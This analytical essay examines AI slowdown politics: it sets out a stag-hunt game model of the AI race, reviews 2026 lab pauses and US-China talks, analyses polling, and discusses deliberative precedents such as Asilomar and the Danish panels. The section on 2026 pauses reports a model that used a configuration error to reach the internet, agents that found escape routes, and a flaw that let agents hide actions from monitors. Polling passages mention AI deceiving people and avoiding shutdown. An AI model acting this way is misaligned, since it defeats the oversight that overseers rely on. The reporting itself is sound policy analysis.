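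Governments can also try to reduce demand by subsidising a substitute. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. The same might work for AI tools that help people, but only if using them cost about as little as using systems that replace people. Unlike solar panels, these tools need a worker to use them, and the worker's wages add to the cost.

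Scientists have also used a delay to agree on conditions. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice genes from one species into another paused some of their experiments to ask how to do them safely, as Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts. They resumed the work under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. They were a fairly small group with few commercial rivals, and could agree on most of the rules at one meeting. AI companies would find this harder, but the example shows that a temporary pause can achieve something.

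### How much trust a slowdown needs

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma people often take it to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking ranks whatever the other side does, so both break ranks and end up worse off than if neither had.

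The name comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pace (develop AI slowly enough to make it safe) or to race. The table shows how good each result is for country A, and the same numbers apply to country B with the roles reversed.

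| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

A should pace if it is sure that B will pace, because 4 is better than 3, and race if it is sure that B will race, because 2 is better than 0. Usually A is unsure. If p is the chance that B paces, pacing gives A an average of 4p, while racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. Pacing is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, and so when p is greater than two thirds. If each country sees a 60% chance that the other will pace, racing gives 2.6 and pacing only 2.4, so both would race, although both would prefer that neither did.

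If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2, which is more than 4p however much A trusts B. Even if A were certain that B would pace, A would race, because 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round racing is always the better choice, so more trust would not help. If sanctions took 2 points from a lone racer, its payoff would fall back to 3 and the game would become a stag hunt again.

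Inspections make cooperation in a stag hunt easier in two ways. They give A a better reason to trust B, and they reduce what A loses if B cheats, because A can find out and start again before it falls far behind. If this raised the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 1.5, A would need to see only a one-third chance that B will pace, instead of two-thirds. Cooperation is harder with more rivals. If each of four rivals independently has a 90% chance of pacing, and any one of them can make cooperation fail, the chance that all four pace is 66%, just below the level needed in the original table.

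Landemore and Tang describe two linked races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. The companies and their government resist binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down. If the race between countries ended, the companies would lose this excuse. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more to everyone than a temporary lead, because a lead might ruin the leader too. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang give another reason to doubt the value of a lead. In a study summarised in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), they warned that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres.

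These arguments concern the actual payoffs, but governments act on what they believe the payoffs are. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump described the technology as almost entirely good with some bad elements, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Someone who believes this, and also that the winner of the race wins everything, would probably prefer a lone lead to a shared slowdown, and would then see the game as a prisoner's dilemma even if Landemore and Tang are right about the danger.

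Landemore and Tang's claim could be tested if China agreed to limit the pace of its AI development and let inspectors confirm it. If the United States is playing a stag hunt, it would do the same. If it refused or cheated, that would be evidence against their claim. Neither government appears to have made such an offer, so the claim is plausible but untested.

In a stag hunt, believing that nobody can stop AI also helps make it true. A company that reads that its rivals will race whatever happens has less reason to hold back, and when it races, its rivals have less reason too. Observer reports that Anthropic has said slowing the technology down would likely be good "if it were possible". In November Wang, now Meta's AI chief, urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither statement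 slowed development, but p would rise if enough rivals believed such statements.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In 2026 AI companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer, and in September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found routes to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. It resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

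These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for a short time without collapsing or losing its competitive position. They reveal little about a longer halt, because each company chose when to stop and restart, was repairing a specific fault, and didn't have to give up a lead to keep an agreement.

The September pause also shows that the companies are far from able to reassure one another. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A rival that had paused at the same time and relied on that announcement would have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI did. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had earlier found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed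 the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tried to supply some of the missing assurance by committing Anthropic to giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. The quick response fits a stag hunt, but it is weak evidence of one, because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. Landemore and Tang also point out that evaluators engaged by the labs and using the labs' own risk limits cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They would add a citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides could trust.

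The American government was hostile to a slowdown. Trump spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditors might help the companies trust one another a little more, but the accord's reported terms set no limit on what anyone may train, so it does not delay development or lastingly restrain it.

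In a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called on Washington to back an international slowdown, which is more than their employers asked for. These employees may have more power than most groups of their size, because few people can do this work. Drago notes that Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer to one researcher by another $500 million before he accepted. Yoshua Bengio has since written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving, as Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*.

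Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, though Rotblat's departure from the project suggests that one scientist alone has very little. If a thousand left an AI company together, they could delay it by months or more, provided they did not join its competitors. But the people most worried about safety are the most likely to leave, so the company would have fewer of them. To make the restraint last, those who left would also need a law that stopped others from taking their places.

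### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so a promise about "superintelligence" may have nothing to do with superintelligence in the usual sense.

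The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This limit on use could prevent a terrible accident, but both countries could comply with it while training models as fast as they liked. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety management, but neither government appears to have explained what the guardrails are.

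In his Shenzhen speech, Trump ruled out going much further. He said the United States opposed any global regulation, or anything else that could control or restrain the technology, and would not let it happen. His government had also tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Those restrictions may slow China down, but they don't reassure it that the United States would slow down too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If Chan is right, the talks could suffer when both countries would need them most, which is if China caught up.

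The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, US officials could call Beijing and explain that it was not an attack. How well this works depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which the investor Stephen Wu called the real questions. Either government could also use the channel to promise to slow development, but the other would still need inspectors to check that it had.

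Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer to a constraint on development than anything else in the talks. If both governments adopted the same tests, they could later agree on which results should stop a company from training a more capable model, and inspectors would know what to look for.

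## What the public wants and how much it should count

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, although their president has ruled that out. In late September 2026, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

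The summer's events seem to have changed few minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already said so in February, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Another 19% chose "about the right pace", 2% chose "too slowly", and 16% chose "not sure", which Pew offered as an option. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds, and its shares for "about right" and "too slow" were higher than Pew's.

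Differences between groups are less stable. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. In a poll around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying so. Some Republicans may have followed Trump when he opposed a slowdown in September, but the pollsters also used different samples and wording. Their results on age differ too, with AP-NORC finding more concern among the young and YouGov finding slightly less.

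### How the answer changes with the question

The view that AI is moving too fast does not settle what should be done about it. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A government could satisfy both preferences only if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to shrink without disappearing.

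People sound more cautious when they have to choose between caution and winning. CBS's respondents could favour both, but Fox News made registered voters pick one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But that support for human control doesn't help much in deciding whether to build human-competent AI, because nearly everyone in the dispute says they want human control. Amodei and Wang, whose companies are training more capable models, say so, and so does Sanders, who is trying to ban them.

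Measured support for slowing AI development depends partly on how the question is worded. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that in May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", an option few people would reject. When Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question about pausing AI research, 51% supported a pause, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

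The pattern is similar in other rich countries. In mid-September 2026, the firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Depending on the country, 45–51% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31–40% wanted them to continue for the benefits, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* on the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. Only the British figure passed 50%, and by less than the margin of error, although the Digi24 article calls the result a majority. The question also combined two opinions, so people who wanted a pause but found today's AI disappointing had no suitable answer.

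Far fewer people support a complete stop. In a British poll by Opinium the same month, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*).

### Opinion on AI that matches experts

Most of these questions concern "AI" in general, which could mean a chatbot or a superintelligence. The survey closest to the subject of human-competent AI is one the Future of Life Institute published alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. That is a higher standard than human competence, because it requires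 autonomy and compares the system with experts.

The table combines figures from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

| What developers should do | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
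|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Institute emphasises that 57% would not let developers build expert-level AI under present conditions. Most of this opposition is conditional, however, because 40% of respondents want safety confirmed first. If they meant what they said, confirmation would raise support to 57%, with only 17% still firmly against. Support for superhuman AI would reach 50%, with 30% against. The Statement's demand for strong public buy-in is therefore far from met, but meeting its demand for safety might produce much of that buy-in.

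Among respondents, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while no more than 64% considered any one of the listed risks a good reason not to. Many people evidently accept both kinds of reason and want the cures without the risk.

An organisation that campaigns for a prohibition commissioned this survey, so it would be worth repeating independently. Respondents also supported contradictory policies. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. People can do this when they rate proposals one at a time, but a legislature has to choose between incompatible policies.

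### What people would think later, and what they would give up

Surveys record current opinions, often about things people have barely considered. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues in Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) that people fear AI before they have much experience with it, since a third of respondents in the six-country poll had rarely or never used it. Experience has changed people's minds about other inventions. In 1969 most Americans told the pollster Harris that test-tube babies were against God's will. In 1978, the year the first one was born, more than half said they would use the method if they could not otherwise have children.

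Bryson Gillette's figures are weaker evidence against Chilson's view than they seem. The firm tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 71% of high scorers opposed building expert-level AI under present conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. But to get full marks, respondents had to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this will naturally worry more, so the test partly measured worry as well as knowledge. Daily users of AI, who are also familiar with it, were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, though this may be partly because people who like a technology use it more.

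To learn what people would think after hearing evidence, researchers have to give them evidence and ask again. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) did part of this in a questionnaire, briefing people on problems with existing AI programs before asking what the government should do. Most pollsters lack the time and money to do this.

Surveys are also a poor measure of how much people would give up for a pause, because respondents give up nothing by supporting one. A pollster could ask about a specific trade-off, such as whether people would accept a five-year pause if it delayed a treatment for Alzheimer's disease by three years. The six-country poll came closer to this than most by asking about national rivalry. According to Magyar Nemzet, 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept falling behind other countries if this made AI development safe. But Canada and Britain are already behind,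 so their citizens would not be giving up a lead. In the United States, which would have more to lose, nearly half of Trump's voters said their country should stay ahead even at some risk.

Behaviour is better evidence than stated opinion of how much people care. Almost one in four Britons told Opinium that the recent warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Most of these had only cut down, and pollsters cannot check these claims.

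### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In a slightly different count by the website Ballotpedia, cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), 46 of the 47 measures decided so far that year had gone the same way. Some towns banned data centres, while others paused construction for periods as short as 180 days or capped a site's electricity use, usually at 25 megawatts. The main exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

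Most of these voters were deciding about the local effects of data centres rather than about human-competent AI. Landes describes the main concerns as electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where nearly 77% voted for a ban, says she does not oppose AI in general (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, also ties the issue to household costs and local taxes, and warns against attributing candidates' defeats to hostility to AI.

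A data centre may run existing chatbots or stream television rather than train new models. A resident who hopes AI will cure her cancer might vote against a data centre on her road, while a neighbour who fears superintelligence might vote for it because of the tax revenue. If a town refuses, the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. The towns were not a random sample. Citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures, presumably where opposition was already strong. In an NBC exit poll cited by Engadget, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question did not separate the two.

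Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. If opposition fades in towns where companies keep such promises, concern about bills was probably the main reason for it. If opposition persists, something broader may be driving it.

The votes are better evidence that people want to be asked. Voters gave up possible jobs and tax revenue, which survey respondents don't have to do. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) connects the votes to a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists, who want both protection from pollution and a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods at all.

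### Who has the right to decide

People can make the same demand about AI itself. When the Future of Life Institute released its Statement, Aguirre complained that developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK". His complaint rests on the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. That principle counts against leaving the decision to a few companies, which make it when nobody else does.

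The companies' usual defence is that somebody will build the technology anyway. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Altman telling people in liberal democracies in 2023 that it was better to support OpenAI than authoritarian governments. That is an argument about who should build the technology. Voters can consider rivalry with China when they decide whether to build it at all, and the polls suggest that many already do.

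A more serious reply is that majorities can be misinformed. Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. The comparison fits much of AI safety, since voting can't determine whether a model has hidden goals. But knowing how to navigate doesn't qualify someone to decide where the passengers should go, or how bad a storm they should sail through to get there. Similarly, engineers have no special knowledge of how large a risk of catastrophe is worth taking for a cure for cancer, or how much meaningful work people should give up for greater wealth. Experts also disagree about the facts, with estimates of the risk of extinction ranging from below 1% to near certainty.

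The question of how dangerous AI is can't be completely separated from the question of how much danger is acceptable. In the six-country poll, an average of 12% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and anyone who believes that will reject AI whatever its benefits. Their view of what is acceptable depends on a factual belief that could be wrong. So the public's judgement deserves more weight when people have heard the evidence, and for now the polls are a better guide to what people value than to how dangerous AI is. Many Americans seem to accept that experts should have a role. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, around half favoured scientific organisations. Scientists could tell the public how large the risk is, but would have no more right than anyone else to decide whether it is small enough.

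Defenders of the companies can also point out that most inventions, including electric light and the internet, were never put to a vote. This was reasonable because the first customers usually took most of the risk, and everyone else could watch what happened to them. But a legislature that lets an invention go ahead keeps the right to stop it, and voters have sometimes decided directly when the danger extended to bystanders. In 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point against opening a finished nuclear power station, and it never opened. In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a ban on genetically modified animals and crops, which makes it harder to claim that the public will always vote against what it does not understand.

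The test-tube baby is a better example for people who defend rapid AI development, because a vote in 1969 might have banned something that most people soon came to accept. However, a failed attempt at IVF would have harmed hardly anyone beyond the couple who chose it, which would not be true of an AI that escaped its makers' control.

It is harder to say who could consent for the whole world. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, yet most of the leading developers are American. People elsewhere may also be more hopeful. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. People can like AI without agreeing that somebody should build a human-competent system, but the result is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American worries.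 In countries without free elections, people have no reliable way to give or refuse consent.

This objection counts more against a decision to build than against a decision to wait. If American voters stop American companies, people in Kenya may get some medicines later, a real loss. But Kenya remains free to develop AI itself, and American voters can change their minds. If American voters instead approve a system that might escape control, they expose Kenyans to a danger that Kenyans never accepted and may be unable to undo. A national majority therefore has more authority to restrain its own companies than to give them permission on everyone's behalf. Someone who thinks the world urgently needs what AI could provide will find this unfair, and the complaint has some merit when the expected benefits are large and the danger to other countries is small.

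## How a society could deliberate on the question

People can judge a new technology better once they have heard the evidence, but much of that evidence arrives only after they depend on the technology. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but does not know what needs changing. Later the harm is obvious, but companies, jobs and daily habits have grown up around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time their effects on the air and on cities were clear, millions of people needed a car to get to work.

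AI is somewhere in the middle of this process. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so withdrawing them would be very disruptive. Far less depends on systems more capable than today's, so a society could still decline to build them with fairly little disruption, but it would have to decide without knowing how they would behave. Collingridge advised people in this position to prefer choices they can easily correct. His advice favours a delay over releasing a model that anyone can copy, because a legislature can end a delay whenever it likes. But a delay can also do permanent harm if a patient dies whom the technology could have saved.

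### Scientists and their neighbours

Biologists made the best-known attempt to decide early. A group led by Paul Berg asked them to pause some gene-splicing (recombinant DNA) experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, and they did. Nearly all of the roughly 140 attendees were scientists, joined by a few lawyers and some journalists. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger, and that a few should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into rules that bound anyone who used its money but not private companies.

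The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA could answer the question they had set themselves, and decades of such research have produced no disaster of the kind they feared. But they had chosen a narrow question. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no say.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA work in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt while a board of residents investigated. The board included a nurse and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. Its members listened to scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the national rules required. The council made the safeguards law in 1977.

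This is arguably the most useful precedent for AI. The residents knew little about the subject when they began, the research paused while they learned, and the result bound everyone in the city, including private companies. However, city officials picked the members, and less scrupulous officials could have picked people who would give them the answer they wanted. A laboratory that disliked the result could also have moved across the river to Boston.

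### Danish panels and a British debate

Denmark made this kind of inquiry routine. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which the parliament had set up, ran "consensus conferences" on subjects such as food irradiation and gene technology. About 15 people with no special knowledge of the subject spent two weekends preparing. They chose the questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. After hearing the experts in public for a few days, they wrote a report for the parliament. The report was not binding, but politicians sometimes followed it. The irradiation panel, for example, opposed irradiating any food except dried spices, and the parliament largely agreed.

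A procedure that advises politicians can disappear when they no longer want the advice. The Danish state stopped funding the Danish Board in the early 2010s, and a private foundation took over its work. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* therefore overstates how secure public deliberation was in Denmark when it credits the Board with having "hardwired" it into national policy.

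In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, called "GM Nation?", in which anyone could discuss whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Organisers held more than 600 local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Of these, 54% never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain. But people who choose to join such a debate usually have strong views already, and surveys of the general public that year found many more who were undecided.

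The organisers had expected this, so they also recruited 77 people who had taken no part in the debate and had them discuss the subject in small groups. They started out less hostile but grew more doubtful as they learned more. Ministers had promised only to take the results into account. In 2004 they decided to judge each crop separately and approved one type of maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. The debate had therefore measured activists' opinions more carefully than the public's and had no clear effect on the decision.

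### A balloon that stayed on the ground

British research funders tried a staged review with SPICE, a study of whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. In 2011 its engineers wanted to test a balloon and a one-kilometre hose by spraying water over a disused airfield. The test was harmless, but it was a step towards a technology that could change the world's weather.

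The funders therefore set up a "stage gate", a point where the project had to stop until an independent panel reviewed it. The panel applied five criteria. The engineers met the two on safety and legal compliance, but the panel wanted more work on how they would explain the project, consider its future uses and find out what the public thought. The funders postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application on related technology that had raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

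Researchers had meanwhile held workshops with 32 members of the public. Most were willing to let the test go ahead, though few were comfortable with ever using the technology. Their distinction between research and use is reasonable, but it would be harder to maintain for AI, because a company can start using a model the day it finishes training it.

The stage gate worked because the funders could withhold the money. A frontier developer spends its investors' money, so only a law could impose a similar gate. The panel's criteria are still worth copying because they required the builders to explain what the project was for, which a purely technical safety review would not have done.

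### A consensus that nobody defined

The closest precedent for the Statement on Superintelligence comes from a summit on human gene editing, which the American national academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held in Washington in December 2015. Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. The organising committee, made up mainly of scientists and ethicists, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems had been solved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

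The committee did not specify which society had to agree, how large a majority counted as broad, or who would announce that the condition had been met. Its statement was also not binding. In 2017 a report from the American academies set out conditions for possible clinical trials and required continuing public participation, but did not require consensus.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In spring 2019 prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on such editing, and some years later a third international summit declared that the practice "remains unacceptable at this time". By 2025 at least one American start-up had raised money to research it.

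The 2015 condition may have discouraged respectable clinics, but it included no way to find out whether society agreed. In 2022, organisers in Britain assembled a citizens' jury of 21 people with experience of genetic disease, and 17 of them voted to ask the government to consider allowing embryo editing for serious conditions. The jurors had more at stake than most people, so their vote was not a national consensus. But it suggests that people can decide such a question when asked it in a definite form.

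### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have mostly consulted people about how their products should behave. The table's sources are Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, for the companies' exercises, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* for the Swiss exercise, and Tang's remarks on archive.tw (2026) for the Californian one.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Force of the result |
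|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model to follow | Anthropic trained a test model on them |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten research teams | Ways to collect public views on AI's behaviour | Not binding |
| Meta forums, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people in 2022, and over 1,000 in each later forum | Harassment in virtual reality, then chatbots | Advice to Meta |
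| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people | The role AI should play in society | 20 proposals |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who wished | How automation affects work | Advice to the state |

Anthropic's exercise had the most direct effect on a model. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from the participants and trained a model to follow them. In some areas this model gave less biased answers than the one trained on the company's own principles. Yet a small team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with help from Claude and some outside experts. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" to give the public a role in such documents.

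OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. One of the questions it suggested was whether a model should by default reflect the views of a median person in the world or in the user's country. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes the company's notice that the experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now", and calls the approach too anodyne. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI could have done with its reach.

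The two public bodies gave people more freedom. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together the Swiss participants, who chose five issues of their own. According to their report, published by the EPFL AI Center, AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up. California's Office of Data and Innovation launched its round on AI and work in May 2026. But it takes part of its subject for granted, because describing how automation affects your job doesn't settle whether companies should build systems that could do all of it. Since anyone can join, it may also attract people with strong views, as GM Nation? did.

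### Whether anyone asks if it should exist

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, thinks the companies have avoided the main question. He argues that they ask people how they would adjust the machine meant to replace them, "not whether it should exist at all". Because each company decides what to do with the answers, he considers the exercises little more than market research. The Living Library carries a similar criticism, that the companies are interested in design rather than regulation.

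In November 2026, Lovely asked Amodei whether the American public, or any other, would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour. He also asked whether any public would allow AI to improve itself if the decision went to a citizens' assembly or a referendum. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published the questions.

Amodei told an interviewer in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. In September he said that joint oversight by several democracies would be "the work of years". Yet he thinks his "country of geniuses" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both timelines, the public will be consulted after the decision has been made, which is the situation Collingridge warned about.

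The best reply to Lovely is that a company is the wrong body to ask whether human-competent AI should exist. If Anthropic asked and people said no, it could stop its own work, but its rivals would carry on. If people said yes, few opponents would trust a vote it had organised. A company can, however, both ask and act on questions about a model's behaviour, and the answers would be useful even if a government later imposed a pause.

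This reply excuses the companies' choice of subject, but it also supports Lovely's larger point, because somebody else then has to ask the question and no government has done so. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, is encouraged by a statement from Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". Even Cuéllar, in that statement, assumes that the technology will advance. A company could also go further than the reply suggests by asking people whether they want a legal limit that would bind all its competitors, and promising beforehand to lobby for whatever they chose. Landemore and Tasioulas have proposed giving citizens more direct power by adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the appointed directors with one (Democracy Without Borders).

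Lovely's questions are somewhat loaded because he assumes the public would refuse very capable AI. The polls suggest that many people would accept it once it had been shown to be safe, and an open inquiry would have to allow for that answer.

### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to consider how fast AI should be developed. The assembly would represent all of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Their plan for a shared slowdown needs a witness that rivals could believe, and the assembly would fill that role because its members would have no stake in any company winning.

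Choosing members by lot makes it plausible that they would speak freely. A company cannot spend years cultivating them if nobody knows who they will be, and they have no election to win afterwards. But a Chinese member who criticised her government's laboratories might suffer for it when she went home, so rival countries would not necessarily believe that she had spoken freely.

Allocating seats is also difficult. If seats followed population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 175 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. That is fair to the people who would bear the risk, but the American government would be very unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies develop AI. Giving extra seats to countries with frontier developers would make the assembly easier for those countries to accept but less representative of everyone else.

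The proposal has developed over several years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for using such assemblies to govern AI. In August 2026, Landemore worried that there might not be time for a full process of meetings around the world, so she suggested doing it in three tiers, starting with the fastest:

- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from the technology, "if anything", and what it should never be allowed to do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
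- People from different countries would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems running the discussions, and correct it.
- Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations, could then approve, change or replace the earlier text.

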